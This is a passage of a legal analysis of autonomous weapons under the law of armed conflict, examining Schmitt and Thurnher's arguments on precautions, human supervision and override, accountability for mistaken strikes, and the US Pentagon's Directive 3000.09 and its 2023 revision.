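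**Precautions in attack** are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is military, giving civilians an effective warning unless circumstances prevent it, and cancelling an attack that proves disproportionate. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. An attacker may have to send a reconnaissance drone to locate enemy forces before launching an autonomous weapon at them, but not if the drone would probably be shot down and provide little extra information, or if it could save more civilians elsewhere. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. For example, if cutting power lines would disrupt the enemy's headquarters just as effectively as bombing a substation, with less risk to civilians, the attacker must cut the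 lines.

The same duty applies to the choice of weapon, and Schmitt and Thurnher call this "the key to the controversy over autonomous weapon systems". The law forbids using an autonomous weapon if the attacker expects it to do more harm to civilians than a human-controlled weapon that is just as likely to succeed and poses no significant risk to its operator.

They then restate the rule more strictly, writing that an autonomous weapon is lawful only if it can achieve something that other readily available weapons could not achieve with less harm to civilians. This restatement leaves out the risk to the operator. If a crewed aircraft could achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths but might well be shot down, the first version allows the autonomous weapon and the second seems to forbid it. The first version fits the rest of the article better, since danger to an army's own forces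 helps determine whether a precaution is feasible.

The duty also provides Schmitt and Thurnher's best argument against a ban. An autonomous weapon might have better sensors than a crewed one, carry non-lethal weapons or make better decisions in a very dangerous place. If a ban removed it, an attacker could lawfully use a cruder weapon and kill more civilians. This argument requires that autonomous weapons perform better in some situations. *Out of the Loop* gives examples of how they might, but no test results. More than a decade later, a law review article, *Programmed to Obey* (2025), still described an "ongoing debate" over whether they can outperform humans and took no position.

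An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The rule applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate, so slight doubt isn't enough. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools, although lawyers disagree about whether it binds countries outside the treaty.

Software could in theory assign a number to the doubt about whether a person is a civilian. The score would move towards "civilian" if a sensor detected someone the size of a child, and towards "combatant" if the person fired a weapon. People would set the level of doubt that prevents an attack, and could set it higher in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. If the scores were accurate and the weapon attacked anyone rated at least 90 per cent likely to be a combatant, up to one in ten of the targets closest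 to that threshold would be people it should not have attacked.

Schmitt and Thurnher also point to an advantage machines have over soldiers. An army can order a robot to hold its fire until it is shot at, while a soldier who waits that long may die. Waiting would remove much of the doubt about who is an enemy. This would work better with a cheap ground robot than with an expensive aircraft or a system that protects a crewed ship, where waiting could get crew members killed.

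### Human judgement before launch

Nearly all these rules require judgement about what is excessive, feasible or doubtful. Some scholars had concluded that autonomous weapons could hardly ever comply. Schmitt and Thurnher cite Markus Wagner, who thought the law left such weapons so few uses that they would be worthless, and Jonathan Herbach, who suggested that keeping people in the loop might be the only way to comply with it.

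Schmitt and Thurnher agree that software will be unable to make the judgements that the law requires for the foreseeable future, but they argue that it doesn't have to, because people still make all of them, only earlier than usual. People make some of these judgements during programming, when they decide how much expected harm or doubt should stop an attack and express that limit as a number. They must set the limit during development if the weapon can't be adjusted later, but otherwise they can set it just before launch or by radio during the mission.

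The software then only compares its measurements with stored numbers. If an attack would exceed a limit, the weapon breaks off or signals a person for guidance. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the limits to rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may fire, which are often stricter than the law. They expect armies to set strict limits for autonomous weapons because no person will be there to correct a mistake.

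The commander's decision to launch matters most. To make it lawfully, the commander must know the weapon's range and blast radius and the judgements others have built into it. A court reviewing the decision later would ask whether it was reasonable, considering how many features of the situation the weapon could evaluate and how accurately, how quickly conditions were changing, and whether the limits placed on the weapon suited the location.

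This was a change from January, when Thurnher had treated the judgement about precautions as one the machine would have to make, and thought it might prove "one of the biggest challenges" for compliance. In the joint article, the machine no longer has to make it. The difficulty remains, because a person who sets a limit in advance can allow only for situations they have thought of, and a commander has to predict how the weapon will behave in all the others.

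Schmitt and Thurnher write that the longer it has been since a person last programmed a weapon, the more likely it is to do something the commander didn't expect, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. For example, a weapon might rely on a study of when people in an area go to work, shop and sleep, but those habits change. They also note that if a weapon's communications are jammed or it operates under water, the launch may be the last chance for anyone to exercise judgement.

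If, hypothetically, civilians had a 1 per cent chance of entering a previously empty area in any minute, the chance that somebody had arrived would be about 10 per cent after 10 minutes and about 45 per cent after an hour. A commander using the same weapon could reasonably rely on a recent reconnaissance photograph for a 10-minute mission but not for an hour-long one.

The article sets no maximum time, and a fixed one would probably make little sense. An hour may be safe in the middle of an ocean, but a petrol station like the one in Zaporizhzhia can fill with people in minutes. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American project for an uncrewed ship that could hunt submarines for up to 90 days and would require human approval for attacks, at least at first. If such a ship received no human input during those months, a commander would find it very hard to defend the original settings as a judgement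 about the situation at the time of an attack.

### Who is responsible

Human Rights Watch had argued that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that there are always people who programmed and launched the weapon. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator who sends a weapon that can't identify civilians into a place where civilians and soldiers mix commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Superiors are responsible if they ordered the attack, or knew about it and failed to prevent it or to hold those involved accountable.

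Schmitt and Thurnher argue that designers could be guilty as well only if they built the weapon specifically to commit a war crime. Otherwise, only those who "knowingly use the system" and their superiors may face punishment.

That leaves a likely case in which nobody has committed a crime. A commander studies the test results, sets strict limits and launches the weapon in an area that seems suitable, and it destroys a school bus. If every decision was reasonable, nobody can be convicted. The law treats a pilot's honest and reasonable mistake in much the same way, which is presumably why Schmitt and Thurnher are not troubled by this outcome. Their claim that humans will always be accountable is best read as meaning that a court can always examine some person's decision, even if there is nobody to punish.

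The article also has no specific rule for the supervisor at the console. It doesn't explain whether supervisors are responsible for an attack if they notice a wrong target but intervene too late, or if they never look. The answer would probably depend on what the supervisor knew and could do within the intervention window.

### A tank hunter in the desert and on a road

Schmitt and Thurnher use a remote desert and a road with mixed traffic to show how the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Adding invented details to their brief example shows what difference preset limits and a veto would make.

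In a hypothetical attack, a drone searches for tanks and fires missiles at them, but its software often mistakes buses for tanks. Scouts have found ten enemy tanks in a desert and no civilians within 30 km, and the commander restricts the drone to that area for one hour. Under the article's reasoning, the attack is lawful despite the poor software because there are no buses to hit. A limit on civilian deaths would make no difference as long as no civilians entered the area. The law would also not require a supervisor.

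Once the tanks drive on to a road that buses and lorries also use, sending the same drone after them would be an indiscriminate attack. A limit on civilian deaths can't solve this. The drone counts the civilians near whatever it identifies as a tank, so if it mistakes a full bus for a tank, it might count no civilians at all.

Suppose engineers replace the software with a version that recognises tanks reliably and can estimate how many people are nearby. If the manufacturer has fixed the limit at one civilian death per tank, the commander must decide before launch whether that is acceptable on this road. It might be if the tanks are on their way to attack a town. If they are retreating at the end of a war, destroying one may not justify any civilian deaths, and since nobody can lower the limit, the commander has to keep the drone on the ground.

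The commander can set an adjustable limit to zero before launch, and an operator can raise it by radio if the tanks turn back towards friendly troops. This works only while the link holds and someone knows what is happening on the road. If the link fails after 30 minutes and refugees fill the road after 40, the drone will still apply the limit that someone chose for ordinary traffic.

A supervisor with a veto can respond to circumstances that the drone's settings don't cover. The supervisor may see a tank's crew climbing out with their hands up, which makes it unlawful to attack them, or a bus about to overtake the tank. But if the drone declares two tanks as targets 10 seconds apart, and each check takes the full 15-second veto window, the supervisor can check only one. The attack on the other must be lawful without relying on a veto.

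| System | In the empty desert | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes buses for tanks | Lawful if confined to the area and a short time | Unlawful |
| Recognises tanks, fixed limit | Lawful | Lawful only if the limit suits the situation |
| Recognises tanks, adjustable limit | Lawful | Lawful while the setting still suits the situation |
| Recognises tanks, with a veto | Lawful, but the veto isn't required | Same as above, with a chance to stop attacks that the limits allow |

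The article doesn't address whether a veto could make it lawful to use the drone with the poor software on the road. A veto might, if the supervisor could examine every target in time, since a person would then be telling the tanks from the buses. But the supervisor would have to stop an attack on one bus after another, and a single lapse could kill everyone on board. Requiring approval would be much safer there, because a lapse would only let a tank escape.

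### When the law might require an override

Schmitt and Thurnher never treat a human override as a general condition of legality, and it cannot be one if a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful in the desert. In some circumstances, though, their rule on the choice of weapons seems to require an override. They don't draw this conclusion themselves, and the argument that follows is an inference from their article.

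Schmitt and Thurnher compare autonomous weapons with weapons under human control, but an attacker's duty to take precautions covers all the means and methods of attack it could feasibly use, including the same autonomous weapon with a supervisor. If an army has a working link and a trained person available, and expects supervision to reduce civilian harm with little loss of military advantage, it should have to use the supervised mode. Leaving the override unstaffed would then resemble leaving the aircraft-recognition sensors off, which Schmitt and Thurnher consider unlawful.

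Their point about time also supports this. A supervisor who examines the target just before the attack updates a human judgement that would otherwise be an hour old. If the supervisor lets every attack through without checking, no judgement is added to the commander's decision at launch.

The supervisor in the earlier calculation prevented 6 of 10 wrong attacks but also stopped about 50 of 990 correct ones. For an army hunting trucks that it can attack again tomorrow, delaying 5 per cent of its attacks by a day matters less than preventing six wrong strikes, so the duty probably requires the supervisor. A ship under missile attack can't safely lose 5 per cent of its shots, so the duty probably wouldn't require a supervisor who can stop each one, although it might still require someone to decide when to switch on the automatic mode.

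Jamming also weakens the requirement. If the enemy is almost certain to cut the link, choosing the supervised mode may not spare anyone, and the attacker would have to rely on stricter limits or a different weapon. But the attacker would need a real reason to expect jamming, because the possibility alone wouldn't make supervision infeasible.

A larger gap in the protection is that the duty applies only to weapons readily available to the attacker. An army that has bought only drones without a receiver can't supervise them in flight, and by the article's account neither the weapons review nor the rules on attacks would have obliged it to buy drones with one. It would still have to consider its other weapons, such as piloted drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, but it could limit those alternatives years in advance by not buying them either. The duty is strongest for armies that already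 have an override but might not use it.

### The four conclusions and the proposed ban

Schmitt and Thurnher end with four conclusions:

1. Autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves as a class, although a particular one could be.
2. Their use is lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others, and the existing rules are strong enough to protect civilians.
3. Humans are never really "out of the loop", because they decide where and when to use a weapon and which limits to give it.
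4. Humans will always be accountable for how they use these weapons.

The first conclusion is the most secure, because a weapon needs only one lawful use to satisfy it. The second combines a nearly undisputed point with a much more doubtful one. Strict rules protect nobody if commanders ignore them or can't predict what a weapon will do.

In their third conclusion, Schmitt and Thurnher use "out of the loop" in an unusual sense, although they use its normal sense when they describe Human Rights Watch's categories. If a decision made before launch is enough to keep a person in the loop, then a landmine also has a person in the loop, because someone chose where to bury it. Schmitt and Thurnher are right that people remain responsible for such decisions, but that responsibility doesn't give anyone a way to stop an attack.

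From these conclusions, they argue that a ban would be premature and even irresponsible. They also consider it very unlikely, because governments rarely give up a weapon before they know what it can do. The only recent precedent they found was the ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies lost little by that ban, because lasers that blind temporarily can generally serve the same military purpose. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate* (2014) answered the main arguments against a ban. Other critics have since questioned whether a judgement made before launch can satisfy a duty to cancel an attack that goes wrong afterwards.

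## Objections to the analysis, and the legal duty to cancel an attack

In Schmitt and Thurnher's analysis, people remain responsible for legal judgements but make them earlier, when they program and launch the weapon. The main objections are that circumstances can change, or something can go wrong, between that judgement and the strike. A supervisor with a working override can sometimes correct for this, so the objections also bear on when the law requires someone to use the override.

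### Judging an attack in advance

Human Rights Watch, as quoted by Schmitt and Thurnher, doubted that software could judge proportionality, which "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data". In *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, Wagner (2012) raised the same objection about distinction. Software can match a vehicle's shape and size to a stored model, but whether a person is a civilian often depends on what that person is doing and why, which is much harder to measure.

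His example is a village whose inhabitants carry a kirpan, a ceremonial Sikh dagger. Soldiers approach a house after a tip that insurgents are hiding there. Two boys with kirpans chase a ball towards the gate, and their father runs after them, shouting a warning in a language the soldiers don't understand. A soldier would probably recognise a frightened parent, but a machine that scores weapons, speed and direction might classify the three as two armed people and a third person closing on the unit.

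Wagner also doubts that anyone could program proportionality, because commanders judge it differently. He describes a general who watched two hours of video from another continent and then ordered a strike on a compound with civilians inside. Insurgents were openly carrying weapons in and out, and the general reasoned that this should have warned the civilians. Wagner considers that reading of the law debatable at the very least, and asks whose reading would go into the code. But a person made that judgement, with two hours to think, so the example counts against human control about as much as against software.

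Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the law requires a reasonable judgement, not a perfect one, and that people set the weapon's limits. This largely deals with disagreement among commanders, because a limit can be low enough for nearly all of them to accept. But it doesn't help with the boys at the gate, because a limit on civilian deaths doesn't protect children whom the software counts as fighters, and whoever set the threshold for doubt probably hadn't considered kirpans.

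The philosopher Peter Asaro published a different kind of objection in 2012. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list him among those who think it is fundamentally immoral to let robots make targeting decisions. *Programmed to Obey* also makes a case against autonomous weapons that would hold even if they followed the rules better than people do. This kind of objection is a reason to change the law, whatever the law now allows, and better software can't resolve it. Schmitt and Thurnher argue against a ban on practical grounds, including the chance that autonomous weapons will spare civilians, but that won't persuade someone who thinks such weapons would be wrong even if they spared civilians.

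Anderson and colleagues, who oppose a ban, reply with good reason that a faster system leaves less time between identifying a target and hitting it, so civilians have less time to move into the way. During the 2011 war in Libya, NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and had too little time overhead to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians.

A faster attack doesn't make the human judgement behind it more recent. If a drone searches for an hour and fires two seconds after it spots a truck, the last human decision may be an hour old even though the identification is only two seconds old. A supervisor's check would renew that decision but delay the attack by a few seconds.

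Lawyers also disagree about whether a person has to make the judgement at all. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), Jensen goes further than Schmitt and Thurnher. He argues that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack, requires an analysis but doesn't require a person to perform it. He adds that software may one day do it as well as a person, or better. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, maintains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2026) that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate the decision to a machine.

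The ICRC accepts that people may decide in advance, on strict conditions. The commander must ensure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC therefore disagrees with Schmitt and Thurnher less than its tone suggests. Suppose a drone hunts trucks for an hour, and a farmer's lorry is half an hour's drive away at launch. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether the launch was reasonable given the risk to such lorries. The ICRC would ask whether a strike on the lorry would be lawful, which it wouldn't be. Both tests permit the launch in a closed military zone, but the ICRC's appears to forbid it in a farming district at harvest time, even if the risk is fairly small.

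### From the desert to the city

Schmitt and Thurnher's clearest examples of lawful use are tanks in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. Critics can fairly object that many wars take place in towns. The best reply is that the examples were meant to show only that autonomous weapons aren't unlawful everywhere, and one lawful setting is enough to show that. Schmitt and Thurnher are also fairly strict about cities. For example, they say an operator breaks the law by approving weapons too imprecise for a city when excessive civilian harm is reasonably likely.

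Schmitt and Thurnher are less careful in the passage explaining what lawyers mean by a "method of warfare". Their example is a swarm of autonomous weapons that besieges a populated area by attacking all vehicles going in or out. They are illustrating the term, not defending the tactic, but "all vehicles" would include ambulances and families trying to leave. The example shows how quickly the discussion can move away from places where the hard questions don't arise.

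Wagner went too far in the other direction when he concluded that the law would leave autonomous weapons so few uses as to make them useless. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Almost all of these weapons have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. A navy wouldn't call such weapons useless. (Wagner would have put many of them in a separate category of "automated" systems, which makes his claim easier to defend but also less interesting.)

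The ICRC's legal explanation for this practice also shows why it doesn't carry over to cities. A warship is a military objective by its nature, and stays one. A bridge, a broadcasting station or a van becomes a military objective only when the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for military purposes. A sensor can recognise a van, but it can't easily detect that soldiers unloaded it an hour ago and a baker is now driving it. People are even harder to classify, because a fighter who is wounded or surrenders gains protection immediately.

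In 2006 John Canning proposed that autonomous weapons attack only other weapons and never people. Wagner points out that this doesn't resolve how to treat a man who carries a rifle for hunting or protection. For tanks and missile launchers, though, the proposal would remove many of the hardest judgements, if the weapon could tell whether civilians were nearby.

The objection therefore leaves Schmitt and Thurnher's rule intact, but means an army can rely on it in fewer places. The ICRC warns that armed forces are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and against what. An army that starts using them in towns can't justify it with the desert example.

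### Whether any such weapons existed

Schmitt and Thurnher opposed a ban partly because no autonomous weapons had gone beyond the design stage. On the next page, they quote the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, which includes those under human supervision, and name two such weapons that American forces had operated for years. Their claim can therefore be true only of weapons without a human supervisor.

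Even then, the Israeli Harpy is a problem, because nobody chooses the particular radar it attacks. It doesn't fit the first of the article's two other categories, "automatic" defence systems, because Schmitt and Thurnher say these are fixed in place and purely defensive. The second, semi-autonomous weapons, seems a better fit, since they say it covers weapons that engage "specific targets or categories of targets" selected by an operator, and radars are a category.

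That wording is looser than the Pentagon's, which refers to individual targets and specific target groups. If choosing the category "radars" makes Harpy semi-autonomous, then choosing the category "tanks" makes the tank hunter in the desert semi-autonomous too, and much of Schmitt and Thurnher's article is about a weapon that isn't autonomous by this definition. By the Pentagon's definition, Harpy was autonomous and their claim was wrong.

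Wagner, on the other side of the argument, also wrote that nobody had yet used an autonomous weapon in combat. He reserved "autonomous" for machines that decide for themselves what to attack and how, as distinct from machines that react to particular cues, which describes Harpy reasonably well. Both sides seem to have had something more sophisticated than Harpy in mind. By 2014 Anderson and colleagues accepted that arguably autonomous systems had been in service for years. Jensen later gave a newer model, the Harpy NG, as an example, and the ICRC counts even landmines as autonomous weapons.

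The mistake weakens the argument that a ban was premature, because some of the weapons were available for study. It hardly weakens the claim that autonomous weapons aren't unlawful as a class, because a weapon that homes in on military radars is one of the better examples of a lawful autonomous weapon.

### Who answers for an unintended failure

Human Rights Watch argued that there was "no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility" for what fully autonomous weapons do. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that the programmer, the operator and the commander can all be responsible. Their reply covers deliberate and knowing misuse well, but it is harder to apply when a weapon fails in a way nobody intended.

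Most war crimes require a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause a result such as a death, or been aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

Suppose tests show that a drone hits a bus instead of a military truck in 1 of every 100 attacks, and a commander orders 200 attacks. The chance that at least one of them will hit a bus is about 87 per cent, so the commander can be fairly sure that it will happen. Before each attack, however, the commander can be 99 per cent confident that this one will hit a truck. It would therefore be very hard to prove that the commander knew a particular attack would kill the passengers of a bus.

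Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, would be easier to prove. International courts have not been consistent about whether it is enough, and Schmitt and Thurnher aren't entirely consistent either. When discussing designers, they limit liability to people who knowingly use the weapon and to their superiors, but in their conclusion they say that "any recklessness or criminal misuse" will lead to accountability.

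Command responsibility has a lower threshold. It makes superiors criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Schmitt and Thurnher apply it to a commander who should have known that somebody had programmed a weapon to commit war crimes. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, so the doctrine doesn't cover a commander whose drone mistakes a bus for a truck.

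*Command Responsibility* (2021) uses the doctrine as a model for defining "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. A court applying it this way would presumably ask whether the commander should have known how the weapon might fail and could have prevented the failure. A commander who ignored the test results could then be held responsible. Governments would have to adopt such a rule before courts could punish anyone under it.

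Anderson and colleagues reply to critics that malfunction and misuse are also risks with artillery and long-range missiles, which nobody considers unlawful in themselves. That is true, and a pilot's honest mistake can leave the same gap. But a strike on a school is harder to investigate if a drone selected the target than if someone fired a shell. Investigators can usually find out where somebody aimed the shell, whereas with the drone they need to know what its software detected, and it has probably destroyed itself.

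Armies can also act when nobody has committed a crime. A 2022 publication by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, covers states' obligation to suppress any violation of the Geneva Conventions and their protocols, and to repress the most serious ones, known as grave breaches. After a mistaken strike, an army could withdraw the weapon, change its settings or discipline an officer for carelessness. These measures don't require proof of intent, but the army would be judging itself.

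Another approach is to hold the state liable. Under Additional Protocol I, a state answers for what its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. A claim against the state doesn't require identifying a guilty individual, but it still requires a violation, and a reasonable mistake isn't one. Some lawyers have therefore proposed strict liability, under which the state would pay for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault, much as the owner of a dangerous factory may have to pay after an explosion.

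Strict liability would help the victims, who would not have to prove the commander's state of mind. It would also give governments a financial reason to buy weapons with an override that works. The main difficulty is collecting the money. The victims usually live in the enemy's territory, and a government that won't accept a ban may not accept a court that can order it to pay. Payment is also a poor substitute for punishment when a commander was reckless.

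### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I is the rule most relevant to an override. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher mention this duty in a list of precautions, but only for excessive harm, and they don't apply it to supervised weapons. A supervisor would probably find it easier to notice that a target isn't military than that the expected harm is excessive. A good picture is enough to recognise a bus, but judging whether harm is excessive also requires knowing what the attack is meant to achieve.

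In Article 57(2), the duties to verify the target and choose suitable weapons apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the duty to cancel an attack doesn't specify who must carry it out. It can therefore reasonably apply to anyone with the power to stop the attack, including a supervisor who had no part in planning it. Those first two duties also extend only to what is "feasible", a word that doesn't appear in the duty to cancel. No rule can oblige people to do the impossible, but the omission suggests that inconvenience doesn't excuse a failure to cancel once the mistake is clear.

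The law is less clear about who the mistake must be apparent to. On the Vincennes, the computer had the airliner's true altitude and one officer suspected a commercial flight, but the captain believed he was facing a fighter. The duty arguably applied if it depends on all the information held by the ship's crew and equipment, but not if it depends on what the captain knew, unless he should have realized he was wrong. The second reading is fairer to the captain, but it gives an armed force little reason to ensure that information reaches the person with the override.

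Software could perform part of the duty by applying its preset limits again during the attack. As a munition approaches and gets a sharper image, it could compare the target with its criteria again and turn away if what looked like a truck from a distance turns out to be a bus. But if the software still classifies the bus as a truck at close range, it will not detect the mistake, so a person or another system has to.

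The duty to cancel an attack protects civilians and specially protected people and places, not an army's own side. Of the four air defence accidents described earlier, only the Iran Air case clearly involves it. A supervisor who fails to stop a missile heading for a friendly jet mainly faces military discipline.

### When a supervisor fails to override

The diving munition from the earlier calculation leaves its supervisor 16 seconds, and a complete check takes 15. Suppose the supervisor recognises a school bus in the twelfth second. The mistake is now apparent and a command can still just reach the munition in time, so a supervisor who does nothing breaches the duty to cancel the attack. Additional Protocol I also requires states to act against breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. If the supervisor understood what the munition was about to hit and chose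 to let it continue, a prosecutor could probably argue that this was a deliberate attack on civilians.

An order not to interfere would be a weak defence. Schmitt and Thurnher note in passing that people must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, and few examples are clearer than an order to let a munition hit a school bus.

More often, the supervisor will be unsure. The separate rule on doubt then applies, and the test is whether a reasonable attacker would hesitate. Schmitt and Thurnher list factors such an attacker would consider, including the danger to friendly forces, the target's value and whether there will be another chance to attack. The supervisor therefore has a good reason to stop an attack on a truck that will pass again tomorrow, but may not have one when an unidentified aircraft is closing on a ship.

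Article 57 allows an attacker to suspend an attack as well as cancel it, which is useful in cases of doubt. If the munition can go back to circling, the supervisor can take another look without giving up the attack. If it can only destroy itself, a supervisor who stops to check loses the munition and perhaps the target. Engineers chose the type of override years earlier, and their choice affects how easily a supervisor can comply with the law.

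Now suppose the supervisor has only four seconds. In the example, the link takes two seconds and giving the command takes another two, which leaves no time even to notice the alert. It never becomes apparent to the supervisor that the target is a bus, so the supervisor hasn't broken the duty to cancel. The supervisor could stop every attack blindly, but no rule requires that, and it would defeat the purpose of launching the munition.

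The commander is in a weaker position, because anyone who approved the mission could have known that a check takes 15 seconds and that the settings allowed four. The commander can't count this supervisor as a safeguard, and must justify the attack as if nobody were on the loop. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets matters more here than the duty to cancel. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what the duty to verify requires when software selects the target. If the munition could have circled for 15 seconds before diving, with little disadvantage from the delay, there is a strong argument that the commander should have chosen that setting.

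The duty to cancel an attack applies only when a mistake becomes apparent. If this were the only duty, an army could avoid it by giving supervisors poor pictures and too little time. The better view is that people who plan an attack must also take feasible steps to check for mistakes, and people who then learn of a mistake must act on it.

In a third case, the supervisor sees the bus clearly on video from another drone, but jamming has cut the link to the munition. The duty to cancel has arisen, but the supervisor can't carry it out alone. The supervisor should still try whatever is left, such as another control station or a second radio. If those fail, nobody can fairly blame the supervisor for the strike.

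Whether the commander is to blame depends mainly on what was foreseeable. The ICRC expects commanders to allow for foreseeable changes between launch and strike. Losing the link is foreseeable on a front where both sides jam constantly, so enemy jamming doesn't legally excuse a failure to prepare for it. A commander who set the munition to break off if the link failed took a sensible precaution, even if the failure came too late in the dive for the munition to do so. If the commander set it to continue instead, they need to show that the attack would have been lawful without a supervisor.

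Finally, a commander might assign one person to supervise 12 drones, each of which declares a target at a random moment in the same ten minutes. On the earlier figures, about five of the 12 targets would be declared within 15 seconds of another, and the supervisor couldn't finish checking both. If a drone hits a bus while the supervisor is properly checking a different target, the supervisor has done nothing wrong, but the commander may have done wrong by assigning more drones than one person could check.

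How serious it is to overload a supervisor depends on why the supervisor was there. If the software was good enough to use in the area without a supervisor, the overloaded supervisor was an extra precaution that sometimes failed. The commander might then have to explain only why a second trained person, if one was free, wasn't also supervising. If the attack was lawful only because a person would catch the software's mistakes, the plan was unlawful from the start, since the commander could have foreseen that some targets would go unchecked. The commander would be responsible for the plan itself, and the doctrine of command responsibility adds little here because the supervisor committed no crime.

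### Blame for the person at the console

These distinctions are harder to make after an accident than in theory. The supervisor had a screen and a stop button and didn't press the button. The engineers who set how long the supervisor had to intervene, and the officials who bought the system, are harder to connect with the strike. A supervisor who never had a real chance to intervene may therefore take the blame for a failure of the system, and the army may have an interest in leaving it with the supervisor.

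The air defence accidents give this charge some support. An Army board recommended a reprimand after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, and the Navy's published summary of the Gettysburg accident left out the broken identification equipment. Both cases concern discipline or publicity, not criminal trials, and the people involved had made mistakes. But they show that crews can be blamed even when investigators know about problems elsewhere.

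Official language may make this more likely. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, observes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that finding a person in or on the loop gives some comfort that humans are accountable. But neither phrase sets any standard for the quality of that person's involvement, so a supervisor is "on the loop" whether they have four seconds or four minutes.

DiNapoli adds that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop describes. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping the distance. If liability depended on these labels, two investigators who agreed on the facts of a crash could still assign it differently. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the loop as a test and ask instead whether people had meaningful control, including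 through decisions they made at earlier stages.

The opposite danger is that if lack of time always excuses a supervisor, one who was asleep or watching a film can claim to have been overwhelmed. To judge the case fairly, investigators would need to know when the alert appeared, what the screen showed, whether the link was working and how many other targets were waiting. They would also need to know whether the supervisor had warned anyone that the job was impossible, and what the commander did about it. Most of these facts exist only in logs that the armed force controls, and a supervisor who faces punishment may have no right to see them.

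## Government policies and treaty proposals on supervision and override

Whether a supervisor has a fair chance to stop a wrong attack depends heavily on the equipment an armed force bought years earlier. In Schmitt and Thurnher's analysis, the law of armed conflict contains no general duty to buy weapons with an override. A government can create such a duty by agreeing to a treaty or through national policy, which it can later change on its own.

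### What the US directive requires

Since 2012, the central rule of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has been that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this rule, the Department of Defense can authorize a weapon that selects and attacks targets without anyone approving them, and even one that nobody supervises, though many people believe the rule requires a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment over such a weapon before launch by deciding where it may search, for how long and for what.

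"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of human judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to respond to a missile while the operator of a sentry gun has minutes. But the standard sets no minimum, so a critic couldn't use it to prove that four seconds was too little time to check a truck.

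Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must break it off or get further input from the operator. The controls must also give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The second requirement is close to a general requirement for an override. But it doesn't specify how quickly functions must switch off or require that operators be able to switch them off after launch, so a munition that its crew can deactivate only before launch could arguably comply.

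The 2023 text also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI. One of them requires the department to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". An AI-driven drone with no radio receiver would be hard to reconcile with this principle. An older kind of munition that homes in on radar signals by fixed rules might not count as AI, in which case the principle would not apply to it.

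Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces start using them. The main exemption is for supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. It covers only weapons that select equipment, not people, as targets.

Weapons covered by this exemption skip only the senior review and must still meet the rules on human judgement, testing and legal review. Weapons that select people must go through the senior review, but the directive does not ban them. Equipment often has people inside it, and the exemption still covers a supervised weapon that misidentifies a friendly jet as a missile, as a Patriot did in 2003.

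### What changed in 2023

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, reviewed the revision line by line in *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023). He pointed out that the phrase about human judgement, which American diplomats had relied on for years, was unchanged. Several other provisions differ between the two texts.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
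| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as intended | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defence exempt from senior review | Weapons that protect a crewed base, or are aboard the crewed vehicle they protect | Also networked weapons based elsewhere, and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No explicit rule on a new senior review | New review if the software, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
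| Request to waive the review in an urgent case | Three senior officials | Any one of four senior officials |
| Lost link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms may not select new targets | No specific rule |

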